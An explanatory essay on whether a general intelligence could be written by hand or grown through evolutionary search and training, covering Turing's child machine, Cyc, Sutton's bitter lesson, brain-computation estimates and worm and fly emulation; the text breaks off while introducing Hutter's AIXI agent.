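# Could genetic algorithms grow a general intelligence, and why has fast hardware not been enough to program one?

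## What is the difference between writing a machine mind and growing one?

People who want an intelligent machine can write its program themselves, or they can set up a process that produces the program for them, much as natural selection produced human brains without a designer. A computer search that copies natural selection is called an evolutionary algorithm, and the best-known kind is the genetic algorithm. The British mathematician Alan Turing compared writing such a program with growing one in 1950, beginning with how much work it would take to write.

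Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had in mind a program that could play his "imitation game": an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he reckoned, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". His comment was that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". The multiplication runs:

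60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1,095,000,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10⁹

Turing also guessed that such a program would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This is so close to the total his workers would write that he probably worked backwards from the storage to the size of the workforce. But the match assumes that the workers never take a day off. At 250 working days a year, their total falls to 750 million digits. Turing also didn't say whether the digits were binary or decimal. If they were decimal, each would take a little over three binary digits to store, and the original total would come to about 3.6 × 10⁹ binary digits. A factor of three or four hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

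The computer at Manchester that Turing used held about 165,000 binary digits, about one six-thousandth of his guess. He still wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming", not hardware. He thought engineers could already have built a store of 10⁷ digits, and that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

Turing's figure of sixty people working for fifty years comes to 3,000 years of work. The computer scientist Muggleton, in his slides on Turing's paper, calls this labour prohibitive, which it was in 1950. A company with ten thousand programmers can now do that much work in about four months, so if Turing's figure had covered the whole difficulty, somebody could have bought the program long ago. But it covered only the time needed to write the program out. Turing knew how fast he wrote programs for calculations,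 where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, but nobody had such a picture of a mind.

### The child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a program like a child's mind and teach it, rather than write an adult mind directly. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. The rest would come from education, which he expected to take about as much work as educating a human child. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) contrasts this learning machine of 1950 with Turing's machine of 1936, which followed a fixed table of instructions for each task. The 1950 machine would take on a new task by changing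 its own logical structure through experience.

He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing saw that this was close to what evolution does, and he wrote out the correspondence:

| In nature | In Turing's proposal |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutation | Change to that structure |
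| Natural selection | Judgement of the experimenter |

Under this proposal, the experimenter searches over child machines, as evolution searches over organisms, and each machine also learns during its own lifetime. An evolutionary algorithm can do the search, while the training of today's AI systems is closer to the learning within a machine's lifetime.

Turing gave two reasons for thinking that an experimenter would be faster than natural selection. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent judge could speed it up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would cure it. But two pages later Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a teacher will struggle to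 trace weaknesses to their causes, so the experimenter's remaining advantage is mostly quicker judgement.

If a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing gave the example of a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and is hit for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. The same limit on information applies to any search that gets back only a score from each trial.

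Turing had tried some of this, and reported that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Copeland (2004), in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thinks this work was probably described in Turing's 1948 research report, in which he organised a machine that existed only on paper. *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of evolution on computers, traces Turing's idea of evolution as a search to the same report. His 1950 proposal came with almost no evidence that it would work.

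### Hand-written and grown systems

In a hand-written system, people specify the mechanism. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. In a grown system, people specify a search or training process that produces the mechanism. The same app might estimate arrival times with a formula whose numbers no programmer chose, because a computer fitted them to millions of past deliveries.

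Suppose a courier for the same app has twenty addresses to visit. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to check one at a time. An evolutionary algorithm could start from a hundred random orders, make altered copies of them, keep the best and repeat. A genetic algorithm also combines parts of two parent orders. The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate. Here it could give shorter rounds higher scores. Because that score measures only distance, a high-scoring round may still deliver cold food.

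Turing also recommended an element of chance in such searches, though his example does not support this. He asked for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, which counting up from 51 finds on the 31st try, while random guessing needs about 150 tries on average. His argument is stronger for a problem with a great many solutions, where a search in order may first have to cross an enormous stretch that contains none.

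A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how, in image recognition, the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which the deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The delivery app could use such a network to check a courier's photograph for a bag on the doorstep, without anyone having to write a rule for what a bag looks like.

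Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. It computes how each weight affects the error and changes all of them to reduce it. For example, the app might have a single weight, *w*, and estimate the minutes for a trip as *w* times the kilometres. If *w* is 5, it predicts 15 minutes for a 3-kilometre trip. The courier takes 21, so the squared error is (15 − 21)² = 36. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (15 − 21) × 3 = −36, and the minus sign means that raising *w* will lower the error. Raising *w* by one hundredth of the slope's size takes it to 5.36. The prediction rises to 16.08 minutes and the squared error falls to about 24.

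An evolutionary algorithm could make similar progress on a single number by trying 4.7 and 5.3 and keeping the better of the two. But when there are billions of numbers, gradient descent computes a separate correction for each one, while testing a random variation of the whole set produces just one score.

A language model is a neural network that developers train by gradient descent to predict text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. An app's assistant that answers typed questions about a late order is probably a language model.

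Most grown systems contain a good deal that people wrote. Programmers write the training procedure, lay out the network and choose the data. Amodei compares them to gardeners, who pick the species and put up the trellis but cannot dictate the plant's exact shape. Turing treated the same mixture as a paradox, asking how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that some rules stay fixed while more limited ones change under them, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the training procedure stays fixed and the weights change.

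He also saw that people could fake this growth. In a 1951 remark quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he pointed out that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure built up into "a previously intended form", which he called "a gross form of cheating". Such a machine would have had lessons, but it would belong with the hand-written systems because the teacher would have chosen its mechanism in advance.

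### What counts as intelligence

General intelligence is competence over a wide range of tasks, including new ones. A program that plays perfect chess and does nothing else does not have it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures general intelligence against a well-educated adult by testing ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Stronger models have since overtaken both, so the scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the totals alone don't show.

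*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard because human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. People are good at some things and hopeless at others, but the human range is still a reasonable yardstick for an argument that starts from natural selection, because human minds are its starting example. Both standards take account of how a system handles new tasks.

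They also rule out a machine that the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described in 1956, which could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Nobody could store such a table, and even if somebody could, the machine would have no competence outside its entries. Copeland replies that Turing offered the test as a criterion for thinking in the actual world, not as a definition. A machine might also think but fail the test because it thinks in a way that no interrogator would take for human.

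Consciousness is a separate question. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it actually felt. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines could do. The case for setting it aside is even stronger for evolution, because natural selection and evolutionary algorithms both pick candidates by what they do. Any feelings a candidate has affect its chances only so far as they change its behaviour, which an observer can measure without settling whether feelings lie behind it.

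### Running, finding and specifying

People who ask whether a machine could have a mind may be asking whether a machine could run one, whether anyone could find the program, or whether anyone could predict what the program will do. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether a machine could run a mind depends on storage and speed. Turing posed this question by asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his game. He could separate it from the question of programming because digital computers are universal. With enough storage and speed and the right program, any of them can imitate any machine that moves between definite states. Turing granted that the nervous system is not such a machine, since small differences in the size of a nerve impulse can matter, but he thought a computer could still give answers close enough that an interrogator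 would not notice the difference.

Chess shows that a program can be easy to write but take far too long to run. In a 1952 discussion that Copeland quotes, Turing's colleague Max Newman remarked that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that analysed every variation of the game and picked the best move, "if you didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years". Turing answered that this matter of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty", which seems to contradict his 1950 view that the problem was mainly programming. The two remarks are consistent if the task is to find a program that an actual machine can finish running. Hardware and programming can then substitute for each other to some extent, since a faster machine makes more programs usable, but the extra speed does not show which of those programs is a mind.

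Even a small, quick program can be hard to predict. One that Turing wrote for the Manchester computer used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing could have worked out any answer himself, because he had written the program and knew its rule. A grown system has no author who knows its rule. Its developers can read every weight, but Amodei describes these as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow perform the system's tasks. Researchers have begun to identify recognisable concepts among the numbers, but have probably found only a small fraction of them.

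*Formal Raising* (2026) traces this difficulty to Turing's ignorant teacher, who can guide a machine's development from outside while only partly understanding what forms inside it. People can grow a program without first understanding its mechanism, but growing it does not give them that understanding. Turing thought the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour "to some extent", which he did not specify.

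## Why has nobody written a mind by hand?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that programmers lacked knowledge rather than computing speed. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier (about 1977) were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

McCarthy pointed out that programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers, but lacked others that two-year-olds have. He thought computers had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities matched the mental mechanisms programmers understood well enough to write down. The mixture of abilities is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of speed, because seeing a room may take far more computation than doing algebra, even though it feels easy. McCarthy would probably have answered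 with his rule of thumb that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person at some task, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He applied this to chess programs, which played at grandmaster level by examining vastly more positions than any person does.

### Faster computers, same software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, reached a similar view from everyday software. Some of his colleagues expected machines to become intelligent as they became faster. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) replied that somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write it. He accepted Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of speed for a given cost every year and a half or so. At that rate, speed increases about a millionfold in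 thirty years, but he complained that software did not improve to match.

Lanier gave the example of indexing the files on his laptop, which took an hour in about 1990. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop, but the indexing had to run overnight. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and old code had piled up. Software is also brittle, so a small error can stop a whole program. But he thought part of the trouble was mathematical. Suppose a program compares every file with every other, and over ten years the number of files and the speed of the processor both grow a hundredfold. The work grows 10,000-fold, so the job takes a hundred times as long on the faster machine. According to Lanier, few essential algorithms scale in proportion to their data, and in plenty of problems the work grows even more steeply than Moore's law.

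Lanier did not expect evolution to help. By 2000, researchers had spent more than a decade evolving programs, and he saw some impressive isolated results but no general improvement in software. He thought natural selection was good at refining a design but rarely switched to a different one, which might explain why animals have marvellous feet and no wheels. He also argued that things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

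The owls are an objection to how long evolution takes, since microbes did eventually evolve into owls. Lanier's judgment of evolved software was fair at the time. But he also objected to the broader hope that software would become clever without anyone understanding how. He underestimated what growing a system could achieve, although gradient descent rather than evolution produced the broadly capable systems. He was right that people would give up some understanding in exchange.

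### Rules for recognising a cup

Marcus, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, credits McCarthy with seeing in 1959 why AI was so much harder than other programming. An AI program needs common sense, which people find obvious but struggle to spell out. Anyone can see the difficulty by trying to write rules for a household robot that has to fetch a cup.

| Proposed rule | Cups it leaves out | Other things it lets in |
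|---|---|---|
| A container with a handle | Paper cups, many Japanese teacups | Saucepans, buckets |
| A container that one hand can lift to the mouth | A cup stuck to a shop display | Jars, small vases |
| A container that somebody made for drinking | A cup that began as a tin can | Wine glasses, water bottles |

The last rule is perhaps the best, but it depends on what the maker intended, which no camera can detect. A computer can't apply the others directly either, because a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels reaches the robot as three million numbers, none of them labelled "handle". Most of these numbers change if the robot moves its head slightly. The programmer needs another set of rules to find handles among them, and those rules have to work in shadow, from above and when a hand covers half the cup.

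A programmer can recognise a cup in a fraction of a second but cannot state the rule for doing so. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell, and philosophers now call such knowledge tacit. Even Douglas Lenat, who spent decades getting people to write their knowledge down, accepted in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

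Our knowledge of how to recognise a cup is tacit, so a programmer can't turn it into rules by introspection. But a trained neural network can recognise cups well without anyone having to state the rule.

Hand-written rules can also work well in a narrow field. McCarthy describes MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood using rules that engineers wrote from interviews with experts. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, provided that its users respected its limits. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals, death or events in time. The experts knew about all of these, but the engineers' framework left them out, so users had to supply the common sense that MYCIN lacked.

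### What a moved block leaves unchanged

Even when people can state what they know, they may have to state an enormous amount of it. In 1969, McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described one such difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

Suppose that a robot reasons in formal logic about three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. C is red and a lamp is on. The programmer describes what happens when the robot moves a block with an effect axiom:

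- After Move(x, y), block x is on block y.

The robot moves A onto B. It can now deduce that A is on B, but not that C is still red, because no axiom connects the colour of C with moving A. The programmer has to add frame axioms:

- If z was on w, and z is not x, then z is still on w after Move(x, y).
- If z was red, then z is still red after Move(x, y).
- If the lamp was on, then it is still on after Move(x, y).

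If the robot can also paint blocks, the programmer needs another set of axioms to state that painting C leaves every block where it was. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 action-property pairs to cover. If each action changes two properties, the programmer writes 200 axioms about change and 99,800 about things staying the same.

An obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless something changes it. Ordinary logic can't express this rule easily, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed logics that allow default conclusions. In McCarthy's example, a program told about a bird infers that it can fly, then withdraws the inference when told that the bird is a penguin.

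Defaults also caused problems. In a well-known counterexample, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a victim. A program that assumes as few changes as possible can conclude that the victim dies, or just as well that the gun somehow unloaded itself during the wait and the victim lived, because each story contains one departure from the default.

Logicians later found a form that avoids this, with one axiom for each property instead of one for each pair. For example, x is on y after an action if the action put x there, or if x was already there and the action did not remove it. This reduces the 99,800 frame axioms to about 1,000, and the gun stays loaded because waiting is not on the list of actions that unload guns.

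This largely solves the logical problem. The remaining difficulty is common-sense knowledge, because the programmer must still list every action that could remove a block, including tilting the table and letting the cat in.

### Forty years of Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project that employed people to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time. Davis (2016) writes in *Evaluating CYC* that the first plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles. The staff later came to look for what writers leave out. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the horse's head is wet, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would write down that horses have heads, generalize this to "animals have heads", and add that an animal has one head, keeps it for life and does not share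 it with another animal.

Cyc answered questions by chaining such statements together. Suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step. To infer that the person is smiling, Cyc needs six more statements:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
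- People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling and combines the statements until it reaches a contradiction. It can then show the whole chain of steps as its reason. But each statement is true only by default, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong. Cyc often built arguments of a hundred steps. If each step had a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

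Lenat and Marcus put the Cyc project at 2,000 person-years over four decades, and at tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and a cost of 200 million dollars. In an early article, *Cyc: toward programs with common sense*, the team planned for about 100 million axioms, more than three times as many. The total would have been far larger without generalisation. Cyc would have needed something like a hundred million rules to state, pair by pair, that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are separate. Instead, the staff pointed it to the standard biological classification and wrote a single rule, that two groups are separate unless one contains the other.

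These figures make a fair test of Turing's estimate of 3,000 years of work and a program of 10⁹ binary digits. Cyc took two-thirds of that labour. The axiom that people love their children runs to about 50 characters in formal notation, and 30 million statements of that length would come to 1.5 billion characters, or 12 billion binary digits at eight per character. That is about twelve times Turing's figure, and Cyc still isn't a mind. A huge workforce would not have finished it in a few months either. When Lenat's company, Cycorp, experimented with larger teams, total productivity generally fell because the work became less coherent and there were more layers of reporting.

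Cyc also had to reason from the knowledge its team wrote down. It had a general reasoning program that could in principle work on any statement, but the program was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team switched it off in about 2013, and Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. By then specialised reasoners did the work, and by 2023 there were more than 1,100 of them, including one that solved quadratic equations and another that balanced chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. Speed was an obstacle for Cyc, but a faster computer would probably not have removed it. Lenat and Marcus suspect that no fast general method exists for a logic this expressive.

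Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped doctors find suitable patients, and another that flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people who had once sat next to each other knew each other. But Lenat had hoped that Cyc, once it knew enough, would learn by reading and running its own experiments. According to Liu's summary, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), this never happened.

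Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that Cycorp's secrecy made the project harder to judge. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. It was a long and serious attempt, and it failed at the point where the machine was supposed to take over from the people building it, but one failure in one formalism cannot prove that nobody will ever write a mind by hand.

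Lenat and Marcus defend the approach by arguing that a user can trace every step of Cyc's reasoning to its source, while a language model's knowledge is not explicit. They suggest combining the two. Their examples of language models' mistakes date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the difference in traceability remains.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found the study of how machines learn by trial and error, concluded from such efforts that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding knowledge, which often works for the length of a project. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation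 becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, remarks that a reader has to go on past the opening to learn what these methods were better than. Sutton's cases supply the comparison:

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls their dismay when a machine that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.
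- **Go.** Researchers first tried to avoid search by encoding what players know. Programs became strong about twenty years after chess programs did, through search on a large scale and learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition of the 1970s, some programs relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical models that did more computation won.
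- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes that their authors had defined. Neural networks that learn their own features perform much better.

Go is an especially good test because McCarthy wrote about it in 2007, when Go programs were still very bad. He blamed this on a poor understanding of how people divide a position into parts and analyse how the parts interact. Programs later beat the best players without anyone writing down how people do this. Speech recognition was also one of the few exceptions Lanier allowed when he complained that software had failed to improve.

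Sutton also argued that the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex because the world is. He concluded that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. Evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent are both such methods, so his argument favours growing a mind over writing one by hand, but it doesn't settle how to grow it.

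But people also put a good deal of knowledge into the systems that Sutton counts as winners. Chess machines of the 1990s combined search with what McCarthy called "known reliable heuristics", rules of thumb that people had written for judging positions. Sutton himself mentions convolution, in which a vision network applies the same small detector at every place in an image. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels feeds a layer of 10,000 units. If every unit connects to every pixel, training has to set 100 million weights. A convolutional detector that covers three pixels by three has only nine. Its designers built in their knowledge that an edge looks much the same in any part of an image.

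Language models also depend on an immense amount of human knowledge, because people wrote most of their training text. Cyc's staff had to find each piece of common sense and translate it into logic. A language model learns much of the same knowledge from sentences that people wrote for other reasons, so nobody has to organise it by hand.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods using more computation keep winning, but asks which problems this is true for. Chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games and score every one. Few problems outside games allow this. Sutton's history is good evidence against filling a machine with hand-written facts, but weaker evidence that designers can stop thinking about the structure of a problem.

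### What is still unsolved

As of October 2026, people have grown broadly capable AI systems. The problem is largely solved if it was to get a machine to converse, write programs and answer questions in hundreds of fields. But nobody yet understands the mechanisms of intelligence well enough to write them down, which was the problem as McCarthy framed it.

Someone could type out all the weights of a trained network, and the copy would work as well as the original, but the typist would have no better idea of how the network recognises a cup. To write an equivalent program that works without training, a programmer would have to know what the weights do together. Researchers can do this for small pieces of some networks, but nobody can do it for a whole language model.

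McCarthy's opinion about the computers of 1977 therefore remains untested. Today's large language models would not fit on any of those machines, but training may not find the smallest or fastest program that can do what they do. One that needs far less memory and computation could exist, but nobody knows how to write it.

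## Are computers already fast enough to run a mind?

The human brain runs a mind, so a computer that matched everything the brain does would be fast enough to run one too. Several researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Their estimates differ enormously, mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a program would have to reproduce.

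### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood its job fairly well, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

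1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The multiplication is the weakest step. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier attempt that scaled by neurons and came to 10¹³.

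His total also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Programmers have a good idea of what such groups do in the retina, but not in most of the brain.

### Counting signals between neurons

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares four methods, including Moravec's. Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals that neurons send each other. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse requires one addition, because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. Carlsmith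 allowed up to 100 operations in case real synapses do something more complicated.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith thought this was far too high because, by one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

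A program would also have to work out when each neuron fires, and the computation this takes depends heavily on the model used. A very simple model neuron needs about 10,000 FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Some neural networks trained to imitate single cells need between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ for a whole brain.

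Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgements, and he acknowledged that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Attendees at a workshop on copying whole brains favoured more biological detail, which would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

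All these figures are estimates of what would be enough, and a mind might need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

### One chip and one cluster

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an accelerator chip that AI companies use in 2026, can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, the precision that Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips, which is large but not the largest in 2026, can perform about 5 × 10²⁰ a second.

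| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Blackwell Ultra chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 1/50 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 1/5 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 20 |
| Workshop, low end | 10¹⁸ | 200 |
| Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" | 10²¹ | 200,000 |
| Workshop, high end | 10²⁵ | 2 billion |

On Carlsmith's central figure, a single chip is already five times as fast as it needs to be, but it doesn't have enough memory to store a brain. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so the synapses alone would fill about 350 chips.

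Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. At those rates, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 5 to 70 chips for the arithmetic, but 4,500 to 9,000 for the memory. The cluster has more than enough of both. Its chips would still have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with a living brain, and the report lists memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammals. Eugene Izhikevich, a researcher Carlsmith mentions, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

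Researchers have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, using simplified neurons, to test whether large computer clusters could handle them. They could not copy the wiring of a person's brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### The worm with 302 neurons

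Small animals make a better test, because their brains need so little computation that a failure to simulate one must have some other cause. The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the figure for the most computationally demanding of the single-cell models, simulating them all would take less than a thousandth of one chip's capacity. The worm's wiring diagram took 15 years to complete and came out in 1986. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections.

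According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a successfully simulated worm would respond to a poke or a light as the real worm would. It would also keep behaving like a worm without its errors building up.

No simulation yet reproduces everything a living worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version described by Zanichelli and colleagues, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, and the worm cannot follow a chemical trail, find a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, combines basic sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl. A living worm also sleeps, learns to link a smell with food and, when its food disappears, searches nearby before trying further away. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict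 the activity of the worms' neurons for about 20 seconds, but they had no body or sensory input.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell, so OpenWorm's developers had to fill the gaps with values from other animals. No one has recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about half of them, at fewer than two measurements a second.

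Some of the worm's signals don't follow the wiring. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift to cells with no direct connection to the one that released them. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram.

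*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the emulation report, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The worm is evidence for this. But even perfect data might not be enough for people to understand a brain. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, but the methods did not meaningfully explain how it processed information.

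The worm example is a strong objection to the idea that a wiring diagram and a fast computer are enough to copy a brain, but a weaker objection to running a mind of some other design, which need not reproduce any particular animal. Language models were built without copying cells, and they already do many things that human brains do.

### What a simulated fly can do

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium, with scientists from 127 institutions, published the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has more than 140,000 neurons. In 2025, another team reported the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together.

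Simulations built on such maps have done surprisingly well. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, made one from the FlyWire data while a researcher at Berkeley. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond, and what certain circuits do, when a fly feeds or grooms itself. One accelerator chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. But brain models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how whole groups of neurons behave, so they are far from reproducing everything a fly does.

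Some commercial accounts claim much more. MindStudio's *What Is Brain Emulation?*, a post on a software company's blog, has "Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain" in its title and credits the company Eon Systems with mapping every neuron and running the result. The post is wrong about the map, which FlyWire published, and a blog post is poor evidence that anyone has uploaded a fly. Better evidence would be a published comparison between the simulation and living flies, based on behaviour that the builders had not used to adjust the simulation.

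### Replacing knowledge with hardware

There is one case in which enough computation could, on paper, replace nearly all knowledge of how a mind works. The computer scientist Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. Shorter programs count for more. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, while one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The agent then scores each policy *p*, or way of behaving:

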